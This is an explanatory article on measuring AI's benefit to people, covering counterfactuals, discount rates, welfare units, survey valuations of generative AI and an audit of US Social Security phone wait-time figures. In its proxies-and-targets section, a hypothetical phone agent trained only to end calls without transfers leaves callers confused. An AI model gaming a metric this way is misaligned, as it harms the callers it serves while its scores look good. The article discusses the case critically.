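# How to measure the overall benefit of AI to humanity, and how such measures fail

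## What counts as a benefit and why it is measured through proxies

Measuring the overall benefit of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how much better or worse the use of AI makes people's lives. The subject draws on welfare economics, programme evaluation and health research, where people have long had to estimate things they cannot measure directly. Governments need such estimates to decide what to buy or regulate, as do firms to defend what they sell.

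Most existing work tracks something easier to measure than benefit itself. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, the economist Diane Coyle (2026) observes that almost all economic studies of AI concern its potential to raise productivity, and few address what the higher productivity will be for. Coyle calls economic value "a moral metric, not a technical one", because it depends on meeting people's needs. Well before AI, Simon Kuznets, the economist in charge of the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), warned that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred" from its national income. Brynjolfsson (2025) quotes this line in *GDP-B* to argue against treating gross domestic product (GDP), a measure of production, as a measure of well-being.

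Benefit is the difference AI makes to how well people's lives go, compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it.

An invented benefits office illustrates these terms. It pays housing support to pensioners and other people on low incomes, most of whom apply by phone. One April it installs an AI phone agent, software that talks to callers, looks up their files and submits their claims. The office settled 60 of every 100 claims correctly within a month in the year before the change, and 75 in the year after. The case is plausible, since the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) includes a chatbot on a government website among its four hypothetical cases. The guidance also says that few impact evaluations of AI in public services exist so far.

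### The counterfactual

The grant that paid for the agent also paid for a dozen new caseworkers, who may account for some of the 15 extra correct settlements per hundred claims. If the caseworkers alone would have brought correct settlements to 70 per hundred, the agent's contribution is 75 − 70 = 5. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the manual UK officials must follow when they propose significant public spending, calls these five *additionality* and the other ten *deadweight*, outcomes that would have come about anyway. The grant is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause (the office has an agent) and the supposed effect (more claims settled).

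Evaluators have to estimate the 70 because it belongs to a year that did not happen, so nobody can observe it. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* explains that they usually do this by finding a group or period that the intervention did not affect and using it as a substitute.

The counterfactual is also rarely "nothing". Without the agent, the office might have extended its phone hours, and some callers would have gone to an advice charity. HM Treasury makes the same point about what it calls business as usual, and warns that overstating its costs makes a new proposal look better than it is. This mistake is easy to make with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice might otherwise have asked a lawyer, used a search engine or had no help at all, and the benefit of the same answer depends heavily on which.

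Imagining the economy without any AI is harder than imagining one office without its phone agent, and adding up the benefit lost by removing each system separately does not give the total. If two systems can replace each other, removing either one loses little benefit but removing both loses a lot, so the sum is too low. If two systems work only together, removing either one loses their whole value, so the sum counts that value twice. HM Treasury illustrates the second case with a railway. Track, stations and signals deliver transport jointly, so it is neither credible nor useful to assign the signals a share of the benefit. The phone agent likewise depends on a claims database and on caseworkers who handle what it cannot. Anyone who gives a figure for "the benefit of AI" therefore needs to state exactly what they imagined removing.

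### Whose lives, how long, in what unit

Every measurement of benefit also depends on choices that data can't settle, such as whose lives count. HM Treasury counts residents of the United Kingdom and leaves out visitors and potential residents, with exceptions such as overseas aid. That rule is reasonable for a national treasury but poorly suited to measuring the benefit to humanity. If the invented office used to send its overflow calls to a contractor in Manila, a British appraisal would leave out the clerks who lose that work. A global appraisal should count them, along with any new jobs the technology brings to Manila.

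Analysts also have to choose the period over which to count benefits. The Treasury's standard horizon is ten years, or 60 for roads, railways and new buildings. It accepts a shorter horizon for a short IT contract, provided officials include the cost of moving to another system at the end. Later benefits get less weight, so an analyst divides a net benefit due in year *t* by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. The 2026 manual set *r* at 3.5% for the first 30 years, but the government has since lowered it to 3% (University of York, 2026). The change makes a small difference for a phone agent and a larger one for slow-moving effects. The present value of £1,000 of benefit rises from £709 to £744 if the benefit arrives in ten years, and from £356 to £412 if it arrives in thirty.

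The reasoning behind the rate matters for AI in a way that is easy to miss. In the independent review behind the change, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, start from the formula

*r* = δ + μ*g* + *R*

Here δ is plain impatience (0.5%), *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person (1.5%), μ is how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer (1.25), and *R* is an adjustment for rare disasters (−0.5%). The formula gives 1.875%. They settle on 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and international practice, then add 1% for the risk of a typical project. On this formula, a forecaster who expects AI to add a percentage point to annual growth should add 1.25 points to the discount rate. Each pound of later benefits would then count for less, because it would go to richer people.

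The third choice is the unit. Money is the usual one, and it lets analysts add almost any kind of benefit into one total. But if they rely on prices alone, they miss much of the value of free products. In Brynjolfsson's example, when people use free phone maps more often, they gain consumer surplus (what a good is worth to its users minus what they pay), but GDP doesn't change. Health researchers use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines length of life with level of health, so that a year in full health counts as one. A newer unit, the wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY), is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year.

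Officials can convert between these units, but the exchange rates are judgements. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* background paper values a WELLBY at £13,000, the centre of a range. The low end was chosen to fit the existing value of a QALY, and the high end comes from studies of what people would pay for more life satisfaction. CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the current figure as £15,920 in 2024 prices. If prompt housing support raised the life satisfaction of 1,000 pensioners by 0.2 points for a year, it would produce 200 WELLBYs, worth about £3.2 million. CEP also notes that children have had no equivalent measure, a gap that one of its researchers proposes to fill. An office that paid families and counted only WELLBYs would leave out the children, so the choice of unit can affect whose lives are counted.

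The last question is whether to subtract some people's losses from other people's gains, which is called netting. A housing payment from the benefits office is a transfer: the pensioner gains £100, taxpayers lose £100, and HM Treasury treats the two as cancelling out. Netting therefore gives the awkward result that, in plain pounds, correctly paying a claim and wrongly refusing it are both worth nothing, apart from knock-on effects such as whether the pensioner is evicted.

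Welfare weights repair this. The Treasury's formula multiplies a group's gain or loss by

(national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for household size. For a pensioner on half the median income the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46. Moving £100 to that pensioner from taxpayers on the median income now scores £246 − £100 = £146, and a wrongful refusal scores minus £146. Freeman and Groom would lower the exponent to 1.25, which changes the £146 to £138. Officials who use weights must show the unweighted figure beside the weighted one, a sensible rule, since a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell how much of the result came from the weights.

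Life-satisfaction scores involve the same kind of judgement, but less visibly. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* explains that summing them assumes every person and every point on the scale count equally. A fall from 3 to 2 for one claimant then cancels a rise from 7 to 8 for another. Many people would reject that trade, and some would add that a person the office wrongly refuses has a valid complaint however much others gain. Evaluators can allow for that disagreement by reporting gross gains and gross losses before the difference between them.

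### From the phone call to the rent

Several steps separate installing an AI system from improving someone's life. HM Treasury describes them as inputs, outputs and outcomes. Under the UK government guidance on AI, evaluators should also include long-term impacts and write down the assumptions behind each stage. The table lists the steps for the benefits office and the most common proxies for each.

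| Stage | At the benefits office | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The office buys and runs the agent | Labour cost, software cost |
| Activity | The agent answers calls | Calls answered, time to pick up |
| Result | The office settles the claim correctly | Service latency, error rate, callers' reports that the problem is solved |
| Welfare | The pensioner can pay the rent | Reported outcomes such as life satisfaction or health |

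Labour cost belongs to the first stage because it describes the office's spending rather than anything a claimant receives. Service latency is the time between a person's request and the service they asked for. For the pensioner who asked for housing support, it includes the wait for someone to pick up the phone, but it ends only when the support arrives. Reported outcomes, which people give through answers, ratings or tests, can describe either of the last two stages. For example, a survey could ask "Was your claim settled?" or "How satisfied are you with your life?", and the second question is much closer to what matters.

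Each link can fail. Between deployment and activity, for example, callers may hang up on a synthetic voice or find that they cannot use it. The UK government guidance lists accessibility for disabled users among the reasons one AI system can affect groups very differently.

Activity may not lead to the intended result, because the agent may answer the call but give the wrong answer. A caller who gets a wrong answer calls again, which raises the number of calls answered. An office that tracked only that number would count its errors as extra output.

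The office may settle a claim correctly without improving the pensioner's welfare. The money may arrive after the pensioner has been evicted. Or the pensioner's daughter may have been paying the rent all along, so the home was never at risk and the daughter, whom the office didn't ask, gets much of the benefit.

A saving in labour cost helps people only if the freed hours or money are put to good use, for example by letting caseworkers take on difficult claims. An evaluator cannot tell from the wage bill alone how they were used.

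### Proxies and targets

The office could visit every claimant and ask about the rent, but the visits would be slow, costly and intrusive, and the answers might arrive after the software contract had come up for renewal. The phone system logs every call to the second, so the managers watch the time to pick up, which has fallen from 25 minutes to ten seconds. That time is a proxy, a quantity people measure because they cannot directly measure what matters. Everything in the table's last column is a proxy for benefit, including life satisfaction, though some are far better proxies than others.

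Judging a proxy means asking whether AI changed it and whether that change helps anyone. The office's two headline numbers are each weak on a different question. AI almost certainly shortened the pick-up time, since the new caseworkers don't take calls. It is less clear whether the faster pick-up helps. Sparing someone 25 minutes on hold is worth something, but it doesn't help them pay the rent. Settling more claims correctly within a month very probably does help people, but AI accounts for only five of the fifteen extra.

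In the second year, the ministry ties the director's bonus to the average pick-up time, and the software vendor begins training the agent to end as many calls as possible without passing them to staff. Both numbers are now targets, which are proxies to which someone has attached rewards, penalties or an algorithm's training. The ministry now also needs to ask whether moving each number will continue to help.

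How well a measure tracks the benefit depends a good deal on optimisation pressure, which is how hard people or algorithms search for ways to raise the measure. Under mild pressure, the director staggers the lunch breaks of the staff who take the agent's overflow calls, which helps callers. Under stronger pressure, the director notices that callers who hear an engaged tone are left out of the average pick-up time, and cuts the number of lines. The vendor's training process can search far more widely than any director, trying thousands of variations on the agent's script. If it rewards only calls that end without a transfer, a script that solves the caller's problem scores the same as one that leaves the caller confused and too tired to ring back. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. In the office's first year,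 when nobody's pay depended on pick-up time, quick answers and settled claims rose together. If the director cuts the lines in the second year, the reported pick-up time will improve further, but some of the pensioners who need the money will be unable to get through.

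## Valuing what users gain

Most people pay nothing for the chatbots they use, so economists can't work out the benefit from sales. They instead ask users for the smallest payment they would accept to go without a chatbot, called their willingness to accept (WTA). Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, uses coffee to explain why this payment measures consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. Suppose someone spends $40 a month on coffee that is worth $70 to them. Giving it up would save them the $40, so they would lose $30 overall and would accept $30 to stop. A free chatbot involves no spending to save, so WTA equals its whole value to the user.

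Answers of this kind are used to calculate GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP. Brynjolfsson and four co-authors estimated that counting Facebook this way adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that improvements in smartphones add about 0.63.

### The choice experiment

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI tools in the United States. In March 2026 they recruited users through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. They asked each one whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, for a month in exchange for a single amount drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 1,908 answers.

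One answer reveals little about the person who gave it, since someone who refuses $20 might settle for $21 or hold out for $2,000. But chance decided who saw which offer, so the seven groups should be alike, and the share who refuse at each price traces out a demand curve. To fill in the prices between the seven, the researchers fitted a logit curve, a standard S-shaped curve for yes-or-no choices:

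Pr(accept $*p*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*))

Here α sets how ready people are to accept in general, and β how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. Taking the logarithm of the price means that going from $10 to $20 has the same effect as going from $100 to $200. Half of users would accept an offer of e^(−α/β), which is the median WTA. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals:

mean WTA = ∫ Pr(refuse $*p*) d*p*, from *p* = 0 to *p* = 500

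The area under a curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer to give up AI equals the users' mean valuation. For example, three users might give up AI for $2, $10 and $300. All three would refuse any offer below $2, two would refuse offers between $2 and $10, and one would refuse offers between $10 and $300. The area is 1 × 2 + ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 290 = $104, which is also the average of the three valuations.

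In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 a month. For the number of users, the researchers took the share of American adults who use generative AI, 56%, and applied it to the population aged 18 to 64, which gave 115.33 million. The yearly total is then

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion

The median was only about $11.50, and using it instead of the mean gives a total of about $16 billion. The mean is higher because a minority of users have very high valuations. For the three imaginary users, multiplying the $10 median by three gives $30, although together they would lose $312. The mean is therefore the right figure for calculating a total, though the median better describes a typical user.

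The published mean and median together determine the fitted curve (β is about 0.41), which shows how much of the total comes from that minority. On that curve, about 29% of users would refuse $100 to go a month without AI, and they account for more than 90% of the $172 billion. An error in measuring their valuations would therefore affect the total far more than an error in measuring everyone else's.

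The researchers ran the same survey in July 2025, when the mean was $98 and the total $116 billion. They give two medians for that survey, $3.39 in their results table and $2.27 in the text, without explaining the difference. The typical user's valuation rose about threefold or about fivefold by March, depending on which median is right, but the total is the same either way. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median was $0.52. Yet Collis and Brynjolfsson put that year's surplus at $97 billion, in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). If both figures are right, half of users would have given up a month of AI for about 50 cents in a year when the total was close to $100 billion.

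Between July 2025 and March 2026 the total grew by $56 billion. Nguyen attributes $31.4 billion of this to higher valuations, $19.5 billion to more users, and $5.3 billion to the interaction between the two.

Nguyen reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The average valuation per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth came from new users. The blogger stevenc81 (2026) had warned in *What AI is actually worth* that if the average flattened or fell, some of the earlier growth probably came from novelty. One slight fall is weak evidence for that. People who take up AI late may use it less, which would lower the average even if no existing user valued it less.

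### How far to trust the answers

Nobody in these surveys lost access to AI or received the money, so refusing an offer had no consequences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that hypothetical answers can be biased, but argue that the bias is probably similar in each survey, which makes changes between surveys more informative than the levels. This is a fair defence of the growth figures, but it does little to support the $172 billion estimate.

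People give much lower figures when asked what they would *pay*. Recon Analytics (2026), a research firm, surveyed 24,984 Americans who mainly use the free version of ChatGPT. Those who use it several times a day would pay $11.80 a month on average, and those who use it a few times a month would pay $4.92. The survey left out subscribers, which lowers these averages, but the wording of the question probably matters too, since people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. stevenc81 cites a review in which the ratio between those two amounts averaged about seven to one. Dividing by seven cuts the total to about $24 billion, and after further discounts the blogger settles on a range of $5 billion to $60 billion.

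Dividing by seven assumes that willingness to pay is the true value, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that willingness to accept is the proper measure for something people already have. Economists have not settled which is right, so a careful estimate would show both. The discount for free substitutes is a mistake, because people imagining a month without AI already take into account that they would still have search engines and colleagues.

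Users who turn down ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan keep the free version, so their refusal shows only that the extra features are worth less than $20 a month to them. This answers the blogger's further question of why about 94% of weekly users don't pay if the average user values AI at $124.50.

The objection about work is stronger. Nearly half of the March respondents use AI in their jobs, and some of what they would miss without it is output that belongs to their employers. An analyst who adds this surplus to an estimate of business productivity could count the same benefit twice.

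Survey answers can also be too low. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, surveyed 1,989 Americans about five uses of chatbots and concluded that stigma leads people to understate their interest in uses such as romance. The effect on the total is probably modest, since only about a fifth of the March respondents reported using AI for chat, role play or other self-expression.

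The online sample matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, but people who take paid online surveys may well use AI more than other users. If so, the estimate is too high, because regular users' median valuation was $36.90 higher than infrequent users'. The user count leaves out everyone over 64, which lowers the estimate.

Of the people offered $500, the highest amount, 12% refused. The calculation caps their valuations at $500 each, however much more they would have demanded, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative. However, a logit curve with their mean and median implies that between 17% and 18% of users would refuse $500, more than the 12% who did. The curve may therefore overstate how many users would refuse high offers, which matter most to the estimate, and this could offset some or all of the value the cap leaves out.

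Multiplying the value of one month by 12 to get a yearly figure is another simplification. The researchers suspect that people would demand more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year, since a user can put off writing a difficult letter for a month, but probably not for a year. But someone facing a year without AI would also have more reason to learn another way of doing things, which could lower the amount they demand.

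Browsing records offer a check that doesn't rely on what people say. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. They used browsing from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict how useful a chatbot would be to each household, then compared households with higher and lower predictions. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points, while time on productive tasks such as job searches and study stayed the same. Households benefited if they got at least as much done in that productive time as before.

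The researchers saw how many minutes people spent but not what they got done, so they needed a model of how people divide their time to estimate the gain in efficiency. Under their preferred version of the model, the gain is between 76% and 176%. They had no data from phones, and their results don't give a dollar value to compare with $124.50, but they do make the survey answers harder to dismiss as just talk.

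A user's valuation also leaves out effects on other people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list addiction, lost expertise and changes in the rate of scientific discovery among the effects they do not count. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) presents a mathematical model of another effect, in which AI gets worse as developers train it on the output of earlier AI.

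In one model, pairs of people share the benefit of a joint piece of work. In one example, everyone works by hand at first and gets a payoff of 2.5. The first person to switch to AI gets 3, because AI takes less effort and still performs well. As others follow, the AI's output gets worse, until half the population uses it and everyone gets 2.25. Each switch makes sense for the person who makes it, but everyone ends up worse off than before AI arrived. This result is theoretical, and AI models have so far improved as their use has spread.

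### Products people wish nobody used

The more serious objection is that people may value a product only because others use it. When people say how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, they imagine everyone else keeping it. Their answers therefore measure the value of one person's access, which can differ greatly from the value of the product's existence.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured both for social media. Write *u*(1, *X*) for a person's well-being when they use a product that a share *X* of other people also use, *u*(0, *X*) for their well-being when they don't use it, and *p* for the price. Then

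individual surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, *X*)

product market surplus = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, 0)

Individual surplus and product market surplus differ only in the counterfactual. Individual surplus compares using the product with not using it while others do, whereas product market surplus compares using it with a world where nobody does. A person is in a *product market trap* when their individual surplus is positive but their product market surplus is negative, which means they use the product but wish it did not exist.

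In experiments with more than 1,000 US college students, researchers asked how much users would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and varied what would happen to everyone else. A negative figure means users would pay for the deactivation.

| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | $55 | $47 |
| The user, when the researchers have also asked other participants at the university to deactivate | $39 | $37 |
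| All participants at the university, including the user | −$24 | −$6 |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 to its average user over four weeks. Yet the same users would pay an average of $24 for everyone to stop using it. Together these amounts come to $79, which on the definitions above is the average user's loss from being without TikTok while others have it. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users had a negative product market surplus.

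The students' choices involved real money. Bursztyn and colleagues said they would carry out the campus-wide deactivation if two-thirds of the university signed up, and students put the chance of this for Instagram at about 45%. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, where being left out should hardly matter, and found that product market surplus stayed large and positive. Dislike of technology companies in general therefore can't explain the result.

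*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief by the same team, adds that 83% of participants who didn't use TikTok would also pay for others to stop. A survey of users alone would miss these people. There is reason for caution about the size of the effect, since only 33% of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without TikTok, compared with the 60% who attached a negative value to it in the experiment. A four-week break that a whole campus takes together may appeal to people who would not want the app gone for good. The brief also notes that students do not represent all users.

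In the surveys behind the $172 billion, people were asked only about giving up AI on their own. The closest evidence on whether AI could be a trap comes from *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, in which Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Each parent answered for four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One in every hundred parents would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answer for the case closest to the true share.

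Parents were willing to pay $1.83 more for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI. They would pay over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers used it than when 20% did, so more than a third of what they would pay at 80% depended on how many other teenagers had AI.

All the parents read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they use it. A random half also read about a field experiment in which students with AI access later scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when working without it. Those parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but they would pay almost exactly as much for AI access as the other parents. They were more likely to prefer that no student use AI, with 57% preferring this compared with 44% of the parents who had read only about the benefits.

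Pressure to keep up is a more likely cause than the simpler explanation, that parents take other families' use as a sign that AI works well. In two further experiments testing the simpler explanation, giving parents a higher figure for other teenagers' use did not significantly change their support for a ban or their rating of the AI product's quality. Pressure to keep up was also the most common reason parents gave for letting their own child use AI while favouring a ban.

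The 60% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Parents filled in the four amounts side by side, which may lead people to write a larger number each time. About half of the people who attempted the survey failed a question about how the payment worked, and the researchers excluded them.

The implications for adult users are uncertain. Teenagers compete for grades and college places, so one child's gain comes partly at another's expense. An adult who asks a chatbot for a recipe isn't competing with anyone, and 83% of the March respondents used AI to look for information. For such uses, AI is probably more like a map app than like TikTok.

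The parents' dilemma seems most likely to recur at work. An employee may value AI highly because colleagues who have it write more reports, and may still prefer that nobody in the office had it. The parents' results do not show how common this is, or how much of the $172 billion it accounts for. To find out, researchers would have to ask workers how much money they would accept, or pay, to have everyone in their workplace or profession give up AI.

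### When the user's gain is someone else's loss

A user's gain may come at a seller's expense even if it has nothing to do with other users. Suppose a month of a chatbot is worth $30 to a user and costs $8 to provide. At a price of $20, the user gains $10 and the company gains $12. If the company cuts the price to $5, the user gains $25 and the company loses $3. The user is $15 better off, but their combined gain is still $22, because the price is a transfer from the user to the company. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) applies the same accounting to a simulated market with AI shoppers.

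This matters for free AI. When investors cover the cost of serving people who pay nothing, part of those people's surplus is a transfer from the investors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion estimate with about $14 billion of worldwide consumer revenue, and infer that users capture most of the gains. But a company with high revenue still loses money if its costs are higher, and an estimate of the overall benefit should subtract that loss.

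Competing sellers can lose as well. Blank and colleagues found that households spent less time on search and news sites after adopting ChatGPT. If those sites lose advertising income, a survey of chatbot users won't measure that loss.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared what players gain with what designers lose when AI replaces human designers in a small experimental market for computer games. Players would pay $0.47 on average for a game that an AI designed by itself, and $0.37 for one that a person designed with AI help. Designers valued having the job, including its bonus, at $0.41. Replacing a human designer therefore gains each player about ten cents, so a game would need at least five players for their combined gains to exceed the designer's loss. Part of that loss is pay that would now go to someone else, but part is the designer's enjoyment of the work,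 which nobody else receives when an AI takes over.

Transfers can also run from buyers to sellers. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports on experimental markets for expert services in which customers can't tell what they need, as with many car repairs. AI experts earned considerably more than human experts, at their customers' expense. Customers who can't tell whether they needed a repair may not know they overpaid, in which case asking how much money they would accept to give up the service would overstate their gain from it.

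## Measuring service latency

Agencies and companies often justify AI by pointing to shorter waits. Phone systems and hospital computers record waiting times automatically, which makes them look more solid than survey valuations, but someone still has to decide when the clock starts and stops, whose waits to include and how to combine them. In the case below, one of those decisions changes the average from about 17 minutes to about 96.

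### How a waiting time is built

Suppose a pensioner rings a benefits office at 9:00 and listens to a recorded menu until 9:03, when the call joins the queue. At 9:04 the pensioner accepts a callback, and a caseworker rings at 10:50. The housing support arrives five weeks later. The full service latency is five weeks, but the office could truthfully report a wait of one minute on hold, 107 minutes from joining the queue to speaking with someone, or 110 minutes from dialling.

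On another morning ten people call. Staff answer eight of them, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 41 minutes. The other two hang up after 30 and 50 minutes. The mean wait of the eight is 8 minutes, longer than seven of them waited. Their median wait is 3.5 minutes, but it would be the same if the longest wait were three hours. To show its worst waits, an office also has to report the tail, such as the share of callers who wait more than half an hour.

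The two callers who hung up after 30 and 50 minutes would have waited longer for an answer, but nobody knows how much longer. Leaving them out makes the service look better, because staff answered seven of the other eight callers within ten minutes (88%), but only seven of all ten (70%). The 70% doesn't depend on the missing waits, and neither does the median for all ten callers, 4.5 minutes, because both people had already waited longer than that. Calculating a mean for all ten does require a guess. Statisticians usually assume that people who hang up would have gone on waiting about as long as those still in the queue.

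### The Social Security phone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits to about 75 million people, many of whom use its national 800 number. It moved the line to a new phone platform in August 2024 and added an AI phone bot in April 2025. The SSA's main published measure is the average speed of answer, which is the total time calls spend in the queue divided by the number of calls staff answer. The calculation leaves out callers who hang up.

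The average phone wait reported by the Social Security Administration (SSA) fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes in September. Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the figures and asked for an audit, which the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) published as *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*. It covers fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the phone system offers a callback. If the caller accepts the first offer, the agency records a wait of zero, however long the callback takes.

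Staff answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and made 23.8 million callbacks. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* gives the average waits as 59 minutes on hold and 111 minutes for a callback. With callbacks at zero, the average is

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1 ≈ 17 minutes

which is close to the published yearly figure. With the callback waits included, it is

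(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 111) ÷ 33.1 ≈ 96 minutes

The published figure is 15 minutes in the audit and 15.9 in Nextgov. The difference probably comes from how each source combined the monthly figures, since a plain average of all twelve is 16.0 and gives a quiet month as much weight as a busy one.

Counting callback waits as zero matters most when the share of callbacks changes. The agency's commissioner, Bisignano (2025), sent Warren a letter with a table comparing the October-to-August periods of two successive years. The last row below combines the table's figures to count both kinds of wait.

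| October to August | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait on hold | 41 min | 57 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 71 min | 113 min |
| Share of answered calls handled by callback | 31% | 73% |
| Published average speed of answer | 29 min | 16 min |
| Average with callback waits included | 50 min | 98 min |

People on hold and people awaiting a callback both waited longer in the second year. The published average still fell by almost half, because far more callers had their waits recorded as zero. The longer waits do not mean the staff did worse work. They answered 29.6 million calls, up from 25.6 million, in a year when a new law raised benefits for some three million people and calls surged.

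Service improved during 2025. The average wait on hold fell from 100 minutes in January to 19 in September, and the average wait for a callback fell from 152 minutes to 62. The sharpest drop came in July, when the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the 800 number. Between June and July, the published average fell by 44%, from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. With callback waits included, Bisignano's monthly figures imply a fall of 56%, from about 105 minutes to 46. The published measure understated the improvement because the share of callbacks fell. The bot had been answering calls since April, so it is unlikely to have caused the sudden drop in July, but separating its effect from that of staffing would require a proper comparison.

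### Is waiting for a callback really waiting?

The agency records zero on the grounds that someone who accepts a callback is not "actively" waiting. Waiting for a callback is less demanding than staying on hold, because the person can cook, work or look after a child in the meantime. But as Kathleen Romig, a former adviser at the agency, says in Axios' *Social Security Administration announces reduced phone, in-person wait times*, "You're just waiting in a different way." The person still has to keep the phone within reach and be free to talk when it rings, and the agency doesn't tell them when that will be.

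A minute awaiting a callback is probably less of a burden than a minute on hold, but more than none. If it is *w* times as burdensome, the average burden, in minutes on hold, was

2023–24: 28 + 22*w*

2024–25: 15 + 82*w*

The two are equal when *w* is about 0.2. So if five minutes awaiting a callback are worse than one minute on hold, the average caller who got through had a heavier burden in the second year. No survey of callers has measured *w*, but it could easily exceed 0.2. For someone whose payments have stopped, each minute of delay counts in full, even if they can do other things while they wait.

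### The calls that drop out

About 25 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended without the caller getting service, or three for every four calls that staff answered. The average wait excludes these calls. Some callers hung up, after a monthly average of 22 to 38 minutes. Others missed three callback attempts, or heard a message telling them to try later because the queues were full. The agency also cancels callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day.

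The average wait can fall while callers are being turned away, as it would if the invented office reduced its number of phone lines. In March 2025 the busy rate reached 29.4%, yet the average speed of answer fell from 26.1 minutes to 19.7.

Luhby, in *Social Security says agents answer the toll-free phone line in 8 minutes*, describes a 66-year-old man in Maine who called at least six times about his retirement claim and spent roughly six hours on the phone. He hung up during some long holds, and the one callback he requested never came. The 25 million includes his calls several times, but the average leaves out his six hours. A field-office worker later solved the problem in five minutes. The agency's website once showed an average of 18.5 minutes just above a chart in which fewer than half of calls were answered within two hours. The chart is much closer to what a caller wants to know.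 The agency had no figures for the median wait.

Calls that never reach staff are another gap. According to the audit, automation handled about 0.3 million calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. The actual growth was probably smaller. Until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses rather than calls, so one person who asked two questions counted twice. After the correction, the average from May to August was 2.1 million a month. For fiscal 2024, Bisignano's table implies about 1.0 million a month, more than three times the audit's figure.

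Little is known about whether those callers got what they needed. Callers who spoke with an employee could take a survey, and 87% of those who answered it said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who dealt only with automation made 35 million calls, more than staff answered, but they never received the survey and could leave feedback only through a general form on the website. This gap in the survey weakens the agency's claim to have served 65% more callers than the year before, since self-service accounts for about 85% of the increase in Bisignano's table.

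The evidence on how well the bot answers questions is anecdotal. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, called the line about 25 times for *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. On some calls, the bot could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. A legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia said the bot had cut off callers after wrongly treating their questions as answered, but also that it had improved dramatically since its launch.

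### The agency's defence and what happened next

The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data and found them accurate. They also found that phone service had improved in fiscal 2025, which they credited to the new platform and the reassigned staff. The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* presents these findings as a vindication. They do clear the agency of misreporting, because it applied its formula correctly. A spokesperson told Axios that the formula was the traditional one. Bisignano's predecessors published the same average.

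But the agency's press release calls the measure the "average wait time", which is wrong for the 72% of answered callers who spoke to staff through a callback. By the summer of 2025 the agency had also removed the hold and callback waits from its website. Bisignano told a House committee that he did not want to discourage people from calling. The figures could do that, but people can also use them to pick a quieter hour, as the agency itself recommends on an older data page.

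The published average has since fallen much further. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives it as 5.6 minutes for the year to September 2026. In an earlier release, the Social Security Administration (2026) put it at 0.6 minutes for July, which it called a 98% reduction from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024. The 34-minute figure matches the agency's average for the first seven months of that year, when waits were longer than the full-year average of 27.6 minutes.

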